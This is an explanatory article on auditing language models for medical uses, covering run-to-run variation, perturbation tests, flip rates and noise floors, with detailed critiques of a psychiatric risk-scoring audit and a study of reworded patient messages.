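# Auditing the reliability of language models in medicine and other high-stakes uses

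## What an audit of a deployed language model tests

A reliability audit of a language model tests whether the model gives correct and stable outputs in one specific job, under the conditions in which people will use it. Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hospitals use them, or are considering them, for drafting clinical notes, sorting patient messages by urgency, spotting missing medicines and scoring risk. Audits provide evidence for deciding whether to allow each of these uses.

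An audit tests a downstream application, which is a language model together with its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), settings, data sources and interface, set up for one task. Changing any of these produces a different application, even if the model stays the same. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) had four models score psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalization, each with four versions of the prompt, for a total of sixteen applications. One version was neutral, one demanded formal logic, one stressed the human consequences and one cast the model as a clinical expert.

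### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A general benchmark asks every model the same questions and reports a total score. That score can stay about the same even when the model's individual answers change between attempts. *Performance of large language models*, a study of a practice exam in radiation and cancer biology, gave the same 335 questions to three older models five times each. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% every time, but it changed its answers to between 21% and 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. For a patient whose case resembles one of those questions, the model's answer can therefore depend on when it is asked.

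Overall scores also combine easy cases with hard ones. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, created 100 fictional patients with chronic kidney disease and asked four models which protective medicines were missing. For two classes of drug, whose criteria the prompt spelled out, every model found at least 97% of the omissions. For a third class, in patients whose kidneys had nearly failed, the models' rates of following the study's rule ranged from 10% to 85%. Their overall scores ranged from 80% to 97% and showed little of this variation.

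Higher accuracy does not automatically make a model more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, on tasks that involve several steps and software tools. They found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between accuracy and reliability, but an accuracy score alone cannot show this.

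### Why the same input can give different outputs

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If token *i* has raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

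$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of $T = 1$ the word "urgent" has a probability of 60% and "routine" 40%. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at $T = 0.1$ they become 98% and 2%. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token. A lower temperature is not always better. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* points out that it may favour the most probable diagnoses and leave out rarer ones.

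In practice, a language model's output can still vary at temperature 0, a setting that should remove all randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so one user's output depends on how busy the server is. The rounding differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change which token the model chooses when the top two candidates are nearly tied, which changes the text that all later tokens are based on.

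The amount of variation between runs differs a lot. Yeh and colleagues submitted each kidney case three times at temperature 0 and compared only which drug classes each answer listed as missing. All three runs agreed in 89% of cases for Grok 4.1 Fast and in 60% for DeepSeek R1. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) reports that diagnoses at temperatures 0 and 0.1 matched in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons. An auditor therefore has to measure run-to-run variation for the specific application, and cannot always reduce it by lowering the temperature. Anthropic, for example, instructs developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings.

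The model itself may also change. A general model name can be an alias for a specific version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, so an auditor who writes down only the alias has not identified which version was tested. Pinning an exact version helps only while that version is available. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, generally available models get at least six months' notice before retirement, while preview models may get two weeks. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 goes out of service on 11 December 2026. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted prompt objects and evaluation dashboard, where an auditor could store and test a prompt, for shutdown on 30 November. By the time the eating-disorder researchers checked the effect of temperature, the two Claude versions in their study were no longer available.

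### Correct, repeatable, and steady under harmless changes

An application might sort patients' messages into "emergency", "same day" and "routine". An auditor could submit four invented messages three times each, then add a few spelling mistakes and submit each message three more times. The reference answer for each message is the category clinicians have agreed on.

| Invented message | Reference answer | Original wording, three runs | With spelling mistakes, three runs |
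|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chest pain and sweating | emergency | emergency, emergency, emergency | emergency, emergency, emergency |
| B. Sudden headache, the worst ever | emergency | same day, same day, same day | same day, same day, same day |
| C. Fever during chemotherapy | emergency | emergency, same day, emergency | same day, emergency, same day |
| D. Twisted ankle, can walk on it | routine | routine, routine, routine | same day, same day, same day |

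The outputs for A are correct and stable in both respects. The outputs for B are just as stable but always wrong. This is the dangerous case, because a headache like that can mean bleeding around the brain, and repeating the question any number of times would not expose the error. The answer for C depends on chance. The answer for D is correct and repeatable until the patient misspells a few words.

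Standard consistency measures correctly give B a high score, which can mislead anyone who reads them as measures of quality. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of each task as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. With the original wording, A and D ($p = 1$) score 1, and so does B ($p = 0$). C, with two successes in three runs, scores 0.11.

Models in real applications can also be about equally accurate but differ in how consistently they answer. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared two set-ups that predicted which students would screen positive on a scale called the SDS. They scored 0.734 and 0.739 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight. But over ten repeats of 2,258 cases, the GPT-based set-up gave inconsistent answers in 23.6% of cases and the Gemini-based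 one in 1.5%. The Gemini-based set-up was hardly more accurate despite being more consistent, so it very likely made most of its mistakes in all ten runs.

Results that are stable when a prompt is repeated can still change when it is reworded. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* measured how differently models rate humans and AI systems. Results from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats correlated at 0.98 (1 is a perfect correlation), but results from different prompt wordings correlated at only 0.53.

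### Invariance tests, directional tests and the flip rate

Adding the spelling mistakes was a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input to see whether the output changes. It was also an invariance test, because the right answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, if the patient with the twisted ankle adds that the foot has gone cold and numb, the model should rate the case as more urgent.

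*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted both kinds of test from software engineering to language software. One directional test added insults such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and checked that the rating of the tweet's mood did not become more positive. Google's commercial tool at the time failed in 34.6% of cases. Neither kind of test needs a reference answer, because the auditor only compares outputs with each other. This makes both kinds easy to run in large numbers, but it also means that message B would pass the invariance test.

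The flip rate is the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the decision. If the decision is the majority answer across the three runs, the spelling mistakes flip C and D but not A and B, so the flip rate is 2/4, or 50%. The flip in C is doubtful because identical runs already disagreed. To judge such flips, the auditor needs to know the noise floor, which is the amount of apparent change that run-to-run variation alone would produce. Comparing accuracy before and after the perturbation would be simpler, but it misses flips that cancel out, because a rewording that corrects one case and breaks another leaves accuracy unchanged even though two patients get different advice.

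Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three small models on six invented acute-care cases, using a neutral prompt and twenty variations that changed tone, politeness, urgency and similar features. By the last stage of each case, the top recommended action had switched in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and set-up. An unknown part of this switching is run-to-run variation, because each comparison used only two outputs, generated at temperature 0.2. Some of the variations, such as a cue to avoid missing severe illness, might reasonably change a doctor's choice too. Harada states that the study measured stability, not correctness.

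### Reference standards and a little statistics

An auditor judges correctness against a reference standard, the answer treated as right, and a score can depend heavily on who wrote that standard. In the kidney study, the wide split came from a family of blood-pressure medicines that also protect the kidneys. The international guideline recommends starting them only above a certain level of kidney function, and Yeh and colleagues deliberately wrote their own rule for patients below it. Against that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 86 of 105 omissions, or 82%. When the same outputs are scored without the 20 cases that the guideline does not cover, it found 84 of 85, or 99%. The researchers warn against reading the lower figure as lower safety. Two kidney specialists agreed on all 88 of their ratings of whether a model had found an omission, but both could see the answer key, so their agreement is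 not evidence that the key was right.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. GPT-5.4 correctly found nothing missing in 23 of 25 decoy patients, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 98%. The same model made no reasoning errors in 100 cases, but the confidence interval still includes error rates up to 3.7%.

The effect size and p-value of a perturbation measure different things. Suppose an application gives a patient an average risk score of 40 over ten runs, then 46 over ten more runs with an irrelevant sentence added. The effect size is six points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the sentence made no difference. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, estimate this probability for written answers by shuffling them, and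 the same method works for scores. The auditor pools the twenty scores, splits them at random into two groups of ten, records the gap between the group averages, and repeats. If 19 of 999 random splits produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02.

With enough runs, even a shift of half a point will produce a small p-value, so statistical significance does not show that a change is important. A harmful change can also produce a large p-value if there are too few runs. To argue that a change is harmless, an auditor needs to set an equivalence margin before testing, which is the largest change that will count as harmless. Ten rewordings of one patient's message carry less information than messages from ten patients, because results from the same patient's message tend to be similar, which statisticians call clustering.

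### How the parts fit together

An audit of the message sorter would begin with its intended use: who writes the messages, in what languages, who reads the output and what happens next. *Auditing large language models* (2023) adds a check that this use fits the known limits of the underlying model. Next, the auditor ranks the possible harms by severity. Telling a patient with a brain bleed to wait is far worse than giving a patient with a sprained ankle a same-day appointment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because a rare disaster would barely change it.

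The auditor next chooses the test cases, which are either real records or vignettes (short written patient cases). They should include patients near the line between two decisions and patients who need nothing. A language model that writes the vignettes should not also be tested on them; Yeh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write theirs and left it out of the comparison. Their vignettes had no missing laboratory values, but real records usually have some. The auditor also picks perturbations that are likely to occur in use and sets the number of repeats.

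Scoring requires several decisions. In Harada's test, up to 40% of one model's outputs at the last stage were unusable, and the flip rate excludes them. Another model's stated top action matched the action it rated most probable only about 39% of the time, so the result depends on which field the auditor reads. In the kidney study, GPT-5.4 drafted the scores, although it was also one of the models under test. The specialists decided every final score, and one of them re-scored 70 items with the drafts hidden and reached nearly the same ratings. The last part is the acceptance threshold, the result that the application must reach before anyone may use it. The auditor sets this threshold before seeing the data.

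### Who does the auditing

The company that built the model can inspect its internals and its training. The firm that built the application knows its prompt and data connections. A hospital usually can't see the model's internals and often can't see the vendor's prompt, but it has its own patients' records and the staff who will act on the outputs. Regulators can request documents and test results within their legal powers, and they mostly judge evidence that the developer produced. Outside researchers tend to work with invented cases through a public interface. Both Yeh et al. and Panda et al. sent their cases through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

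*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) holds that application audits typically need less access than audits of the model itself, and every test described above needs only inputs and outputs. Explaining a result is harder with only that access. In the kidney study, the researchers could not tell how much of DeepSeek R1's inconsistency came from the model and how much from the provider's machines, because a single provider served nearly all of each model's answers. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* also recommends testing both before and after deployment. A hospital is better placed to do the later testing than a researcher using invented patients.

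Most fully developed audits are medical. Medicine has published guidelines that can serve as a reference standard, clinicians who already rank cases by urgency, and reporting checklists for such studies. A hospital or regulator must also approve or reject an application before it reaches patients.

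## Adding irrelevant facts to psychiatric risk assessments

Medical records contain many facts that are irrelevant to the decision at hand. An irrelevant-feature test, a kind of invariance test, adds more of them on purpose. For a psychiatric audit based on this idea, Panda and colleagues generated 50 fictional patients, each with 15 features that they counted as clinically relevant, and asked language models for each patient's risk of hospitalization. They then added facts such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate, in random batches of five, until every profile contained 50 such facts.

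That makes 11 versions of each patient, the bare profile and ten longer ones. Four models scored every version five times under each of four prompts, producing 50 × 11 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 44,000 outputs from only 50 patients. Extra reruns reduce what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise, but not the data noise that comes from the choice of cases.

The profiles also contain only 15 features: age, body mass index, sleep, alcohol, smoking, diagnosis, family history, a depression rating, two questions about mood and energy, and five social characteristics such as race and employment. They omit earlier admissions and suicidal thoughts, which a psychiatrist would certainly ask about. With so little clinical information, irrelevant facts may change a model's assessment more than they would with a full record.

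### How the audit measures instability

For a given model and prompt, let $\bar r_0$ be a patient's average score over five runs on the bare profile, and $\bar r_t$ the average over five runs after $t$ batches of irrelevant facts. Predictive instability is the distance between them:

$$\Delta_t = |\bar r_t - \bar r_0|$$

Here is the calculation for one invented patient, scored from 0 to 100.

| Version of the profile | Scores in five runs | Average | Instability |
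|---|---|---|---|
| 15 clinical features only | 34, 46, 40, 43, 37 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 irrelevant facts added | 41, 47, 38, 50, 44 | 44 | 4 |
| 10 irrelevant facts added | 32, 40, 35, 39, 34 | 36 | 4 |

The vertical bars in the formula remove the direction of the change. This patient's average first rises by four points and then drops to four points below where it started, and the instability is 4 both times. The measure therefore cannot show that patients' scores went up, though the abstract's phrase "increase in the absolute mean predicted hospitalization risk" is easy to misread that way.

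Whether four points matter depends on how the hospital uses the score. If it admitted everyone above 42, the added facts would move this patient over the cutoff and then back under it. With a cutoff of 60, the decision would not change. The audit sets no cutoff, so it measures how far scores move but not how often decisions would change (the flip rate).

### The two regression models

Panda and colleagues wanted to know whether instability grows as the facts pile up. Each patient contributes ten measurements, and these are clustered, because some patients' scores swing widely at every step. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each patient an individual offset. For each of the sixteen combinations of model and prompt, the researchers specified

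$$\Delta_{kt} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 t + u_k + \varepsilon_{kt}$$

where $k$ is the patient and $t$ is the number of batches added, from 1 to 10. The intercept $\alpha_0$ sets the general level of instability. The slope $\alpha_1$ is the extra instability that comes with each further batch, and it is the number of interest. The offset $u_k$ is how far patient $k$ sits above or below the average line, and $\varepsilon_{kt}$ is whatever is left over. If $\alpha_1$ were 0.3, the expected instability would be 2.7 points higher after ten batches than after one.

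A larger regression, which the researchers fitted once per language model, combines the four prompts:

$$\Delta_{pkt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_{2p} + \beta_{3p}\, t + u_k + \varepsilon_{pkt}$$

The neutral prompt is the point of comparison, so its $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are zero, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are its level and slope. (The researchers call $\beta_1$ an intercept in the caption of their results table, but it is a slope in the equation.) For each of the other prompts, $\beta_{2p}$ is the difference in level and $\beta_{3p}$ the difference in slope. If $\beta_0 = 3$ and $\beta_1 = 0.2$, for example, expected instability under the neutral prompt rises from 3.2 after one batch to 5 after ten. If the logical prompt has $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = -0.1$, its expected instability starts higher, at 5.1, but climbs more slowly, to 6.

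Both regressions assume that the leftover errors are independent, which is doubtful here. The facts accumulate, so if a model's score shifts because the second batch includes the fact that the patient is bilingual, that shift carries into the score for every later batch. All ten measurements also share one baseline average, including its random error. The patient offset absorbs some of this dependence, but probably not all of it, so the true p-values are likely larger than the published ones.

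### Only half of the slopes pass

Each language model gets 11 tests: four slopes from the simpler regression, plus one $\beta_1$, three $\beta_2$ and three $\beta_3$ from the larger one. With so many tests, some small p-values will turn up by chance. Panda and colleagues therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 11, a Bonferroni correction, and set their own threshold at about 0.004. These are the p-values for the sixteen slopes:

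| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgment | Human impact | Logical | Slopes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 | 0 |

Eight of the sixteen slopes pass. The abstract's claim of a significant increase "across all models and prompts" is therefore too strong, even without the correction, since only ten slopes have p-values below 0.05. In the results section, the researchers mostly go back to the 0.05 threshold. For instance, they count Claude's p-value of 0.012 under the clinical prompt as significant.

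The eight nonsignificant results don't show that those applications are stable. To show stability, the auditors would have needed an equivalence margin. The results table also gives p-values but not slopes, so a statistically significant slope could still be too shallow to matter.

Claude's unusual p-value of 0.999 under the logical prompt suggests that its instability fell as facts were added, because the test is one-sided and looks only for an increase. The larger regression supports this, since Claude's slope under the logical prompt differs from its upward slope under the neutral prompt (p < 0.001). The researchers call this difference the most significant result in the dataset but do not mention its direction. Claude's instability under the logical prompt probably started high and then fell.

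### Prompt style as something to audit

In the larger regression, four of the 24 prompt terms across the four models pass the corrected significance threshold, all of them for the logical prompt. This prompt changed the level of instability for Claude and Gemini, and the slope for Claude and GPT-4o mini. Panda and colleagues write that it had significant effects on all four models, but the p-value for Llama is 0.042, which misses the corrected threshold. Neither the human-impact prompt nor the clinical prompt differed significantly from the neutral one for any model after correction, although average instability was lowest under the clinical prompt.

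It is hard to tell which aspect of the logical prompt was responsible, because the prompts differ in more than tone. The researchers describe the styles in terms of classical rhetoric (logos, pathos and ethos), but the logical and clinical versions also require the features' contributions to add up exactly to the score. The logical version also rules out any "population-level risk", and the human-impact version includes an instruction to emphasize vulnerability. To isolate tone, an auditor would keep the arithmetic requirement the same in all four prompts.

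All of these terms concern instability, and each prompt has its own baseline, so they don't show whether the same bare profile scores 30 under one prompt and 50 under another. A hospital choosing between prompts would probably want to know that first, and the researchers could find out from the outputs they already have.

### Weights for driving licences and litter

The researchers also asked the models how much each feature contributed to the score, and why. Some answers were strange. Having a driving licence added 0.5 to the risk because of a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence", a reason that would make more sense for a patient without a licence. Being bilingual subtracted 0.5, donating blood 0.2 and picking up litter 0.1, while using public transport added 0.1. The models gave weights of about the same size to features such as age and, in some cases, even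 the current diagnosis.

Panda and colleagues interpret the weights as an implicit moral judgment, with models rewarding behaviour that looks prosocial or healthy. This fits blood donation and litter quite well, but coffee (−0.1) and favourite sport (−0.2) less well, and the size and even the sign of the weights varied from patient to patient. The researchers give examples without counting how often each pattern occurred. They also point out that nothing in the audit confirms that the stated weights produced the score. A model can state a weight for litter even if litter did not affect its answer.

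The prompts probably encouraged this by requiring the model to give every feature a weight, including chocolate, and to leave out baseline risk. A model asked only for a score might ignore chocolate. But these requirements can't fully explain the instability, because the clinical prompt also required an exact sum and was the most stable on average. Running the same profiles with a prompt that asks only for the score would help determine how much these requirements contributed.

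### The noise floor

Suppose the irrelevant facts have no effect whatsoever. The instability still won't be zero, because the two averages come from different runs. If single scores vary from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, an average of five has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt5$, and the difference between two such averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/5}$, or about $0.63\sigma$. A normally distributed quantity centred on zero lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations away from zero. So the expected instability with no effect at all is

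$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \times \sigma \approx 0.50\,\sigma$$

For the invented patient above, $\sigma$ is about 4.7, so the noise floor is 2.4 points. A gap of 4 points or more would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

The bare profile, on the other hand, has an instability of exactly zero by definition, because it is the distance between an average and itself. A graph of instability therefore starts at zero and jumps to the noise floor as soon as the first batch arrives, whatever that batch contains. Panda and colleagues report just such a jump. In all four models the first five facts produced the largest single shift, and the researchers conclude that models are more sensitive to the first irrelevant information than to its accumulation. Part of the jump may be an artefact. How much depends on $\sigma$, and the main text gives neither that nor the temperature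 nor the scale of the scores. (If the prompts left the scale open too, some of the instability could come from a model scoring out of 10 in one run and out of 100 in the next.)

Simple arithmetic could also produce a large first step. If a model gives every fact a small weight, as likely to be positive as negative, the weights partly cancel, and the score's average distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of facts. If the first batch moves the score by 1 point on average, two batches move it by 1.41, three by 1.73 and four by 2. The steps get smaller even though the model reacts just as strongly to the twentieth fact as to the first. In that case the model really is sensitive to irrelevant facts, and the levelling-off doesn't mean it has stopped reacting to them.

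The slopes are better evidence than the jump, because the noise floor raises all ten longer versions by about the same amount and so mostly affects the intercept. But if scores became more erratic as the profiles grew, $\sigma$ would rise, and the floor would rise with it. The abstract mentions growing output variability, so a rising floor may have contributed to the eight slopes that pass.

A second baseline batch would correct for the floor. The auditor runs the bare profile five more times and measures how far the new average is from the old one. If the invented patient's second average is 42, the distance is 2, compared with 4 after the first five facts. For one patient, both distances are mostly chance, but the average distance between baselines over 50 patients shows how much the scores vary when no facts are added. The facts have an effect if the average instability after adding them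 is clearly above this baseline distance. The second batch would have taken 4,000 more outputs, 9% more than the audit used. The auditor should mix the extra runs with the others in random order, so that any change on the provider's side affects both equally.

Subtracting the floor from the average instability underestimates the effect of the added facts. If the facts shift every patient's score by 3 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of 3, the average instability is about 3.5 and the floor about 2.4, so subtracting leaves only 1.1. Squared differences work better because variances add. The average squared difference is 18 with the facts and 9 between baselines, which leaves 9, and its square root is the correct 3 points.

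The existing outputs are enough for a rough estimate of the floor, without a second batch. The floor is half of $\sigma$, which can be estimated from the spread among the five repeats. The researchers collected the repeats to capture this variation, but their instability measure uses only the averages.

The noise floor and the effect also have to be in the same units. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well three models call software tools. They ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0, then changed the wording or layout of the requests in four harmless ways. They report that these changes produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as reruns did. But they measured the spread of results on single tasks for the changes and the spread of averages over all 150 tasks for the reruns, and averages naturally vary less. It is fairer to compare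 how often two results for the same task disagree. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is also in the psychiatric audit, their tables imply that two reruns disagreed on about 1.0% of tasks, and so did two versions of a request. The tables imply that reruns of the other two models disagreed less often than versions did, on 0.1% of tasks against 2.5% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1.2% against 3.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

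### These facts, or any added text?

A second baseline accounts for run-to-run variation, but it can't show whether a model reacted to what the facts said about the patient or merely to a longer and different prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier study in which small edits to 100 patient descriptions, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding hedges like "maybe", seemed to change triage decisions. They compared 24 combinations of four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama models. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than resampling the same prompt. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of a harmless paraphrase that changed about as many words.

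Yang and colleagues also found that the smaller model's answers flipped more often when a paraphrase changed more of the text. On the question of whether the patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% when 5% of the text changed to 14% when 60% did. This matters for the psychiatric audit because its profiles grow from 15 features to 65, and a model that is sensitive to the amount of text would show a rising slope no matter what the text was about. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a clinical description can shift its meaning slightly, and that the paraphrase test may then miss real effects.

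A suitable control for irrelevant facts would be filler of the same length that contains no information about the patient, such as form numbers and blank fields. Another option is to repeat facts the model already has. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model receives evidence piece by piece and decides when to make a diagnosis. At several points the researchers either repeated an earlier piece of evidence or added a remark such as "The weather is sunny today." Neither gave the model new information about the illness, but whether the researchers used repetition or a remark affected whether the model made a diagnosis and what it diagnosed.

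If adding form numbers changed the psychiatric scores as much as adding facts about litter and blood donation does, the moral-judgment explanation would lose most of its support. The application would fail the invariance test either way, but the remedy would differ. A hospital could remove lifestyle facts from the input if moral judgment were the cause, and would have to standardize the input's length and layout if any added text changed the scores.

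### No correct score, and facts that may matter

The audit has no reference standard. If an added fact moves a score from 40 to 44, nobody knows whether 44 is worse.

Assessments of the risk of psychiatric hospitalisation can be checked against hospital admission records. Taquet, Fazel and Rush (2025), in *Transdiagnostic early warning score for psychiatric hospitalisation*, built a conventional statistical score from repeated clinician ratings of symptoms and functioning, along with age, gender and diagnosis. They checked it against the records of 37,049 American outpatients, of whom 531 (1.4%) entered psychiatric hospital within six months. At organisations whose data were not used to build the score, it reached a c-index of 0.80, meaning that in about 80% of comparable pairs of patients, the one who was hospitalised sooner had the higher score.

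At that admission rate, a group of 50 patients would include fewer than one admission on average, so checking a language model's scores against outcomes would take thousands of records. The scores in the audit also can't be probabilities in the ordinary sense, because the prompts told models to leave out baseline risk. When only one or two patients in a hundred are admitted, the baseline mostly determines each patient's probability.

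Some of the "irrelevant" facts may be relevant. One item on the list is whether the patient exercises. *Exercise to treat depression yields similar results to therapy and antidepressants*, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, summarises 73 trials with nearly 5,000 adults and reports a moderate reduction in depressive symptoms. Another is relationship status. Corderoy, Large and colleagues (2024), in *Factors associated with involuntary mental healthcare in New South Wales, Australia*, analysed about 166,000 psychiatric admissions and found that unmarried patients had 1.62 times the odds of receiving involuntary rather than voluntary care. Muhammad, Talpur and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Predictors of 30-Day Readmission to Acute Psychiatric Wards*, pooled five studies and found that patients readmitted within a month had 1.52 times the odds of being unmarried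 compared with those who were not, though the studies differed a lot.

None of this research measures the risk of a first admission, and the associations need not be causal. Still, a model that gives a slightly higher score to a patient who is single is not obviously making a mistake. If the batches are random, the first five facts have about a 19% chance of including exercise or relationship status, and the longest profiles always include both. Before the test, an auditor could ask two psychiatrists to rate every candidate fact, keep the ones both call irrelevant, and analyse the disputed ones separately.

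*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the same stepwise design to chest X-rays. The researchers placed up to five older reports before the current case, on body parts such as the knee, the wrist and the brain, and measured performance as the number grew. Because this task has right answers, they could tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Relevance is a problem here too, because one of the five reports was an earlier chest X-ray, which a radiologist would want to see. The older reports were also deliberately misleading, always normal when the current X-ray was abnormal and abnormal when it was normal, which makes this a harder test than adding ordinary irrelevant reports.

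The psychiatric profiles are complete, orderly lists, whereas real notes are narratives with gaps and ambiguity. Panda and colleagues admit that instability could look different with real notes. Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that most real records may already contain enough noise to make models unreliable. Few psychiatric notes mention a favourite supermarket, and most contain far more clinical detail than these profiles. Newer models have also replaced all four that the audit tested, so its p-values are weak evidence about an application that a hospital might buy now.

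### How a hospital could use the design

The design is still useful, and it is inexpensive. Adding irrelevant facts in steps shows how a score changes as they accumulate, and each patient serves as their own control. A hospital would need to test only its own application with the prompt it plans to use, rather than four models and four prompts, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes that prompt.

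A repaired version might take 50 of the hospital's own records, with names removed, and run each one in 11 batches of five. Two batches would use the unmodified record. Four would add 5, 10, 25 and 50 irrelevant facts, and another four would add filler of the same lengths. The last would add something that ought to raise the risk, such as a recent suicide attempt. Without this last batch, an application that ignored all new information would pass. Yang and colleagues included a similar check on their own method. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases.

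The test takes 50 × 11 × 5 = 2,750 outputs, as many as the psychiatric audit used for each of its sixteen applications. Before running it, the hospital would write down its decision cutoff and the largest shift it would accept. Fifty records are enough to expose a serious problem, but even if no patient crosses the cutoff, the true flip rate could still be almost 6%. Getting that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 patients with no flips.

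## Rewording patient messages and changing who the patient is

The psychiatric audit added irrelevant facts to a record. An auditor can also reword a patient's message without changing the facts, or change who the patient is. Real patients misspell words, panic, hedge and write in a second language, and a model that sorts their messages should give the same advice however they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using nine kinds of change.

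The messages came from OncQA and r/AskaDocs. OncQA pairs questions from cancer patients with short, fictional summaries of their records, generated by GPT-4. r/AskaDocs contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their health. The researchers removed cases in which gender matters medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, and kept 61 messages from OncQA and 147 from r/AskaDocs. These total 208, although the reported output counts imply 225. The researchers tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered every version of every message three times at a temperature of 0.7.

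### Nine versions of one message

One of the invented patients is a 51-year-old woman who takes two immunotherapy drugs for melanoma. Here is part of her message in five of the versions.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days" |
| Uncertain | "I think I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" |
| Colourful | "Oh god, I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" |
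| Typing errors | "a rash on my arms and legs over the pastV feWw days" |
| Capitals | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" |

Simple programs made five of the nine changes: typing errors in 3% of characters, extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions, all capitals, all lower case, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. Llama 3 8B made the other four: adding hedges, adding dramatic language, swapping the patient's gender, and removing the patient's gender. The researchers chose each change to represent a group of patients. For example, hedging represents people with health anxiety, while stray spaces and typing errors represent people with limited English or little experience with computers.

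The models wrote their advice as free text. Llama 3 8B then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions: should the patient manage the problem at home, should they come in to be seen, and do they need a resource such as a blood test, scan or referral? This small model had also written some of the test messages and was one of the models being tested. The researchers checked the extracted answers by hand.

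### How often the advice changed

Gourabathina and colleagues measured the noise floor and subtracted it, which the psychiatric audit did not do. The table gives their results for the question about managing at home, averaged over the four models, in percentage points above the noise floor. "Less care" means that the model switched from advising against managing at home to recommending it. The last column counts the changes to less care that contradicted a clinician's answer, and covers only patients for whom that answer was available.

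| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
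| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Clinicians' answers covered roughly 137 patients, so the 5.9 points for colourful language correspond to about eight patients. The margins of error in the first column are wide, between 2 and 5 points. Advice on the other two questions changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points for visits and 0.3 to 6.9 points for resources.

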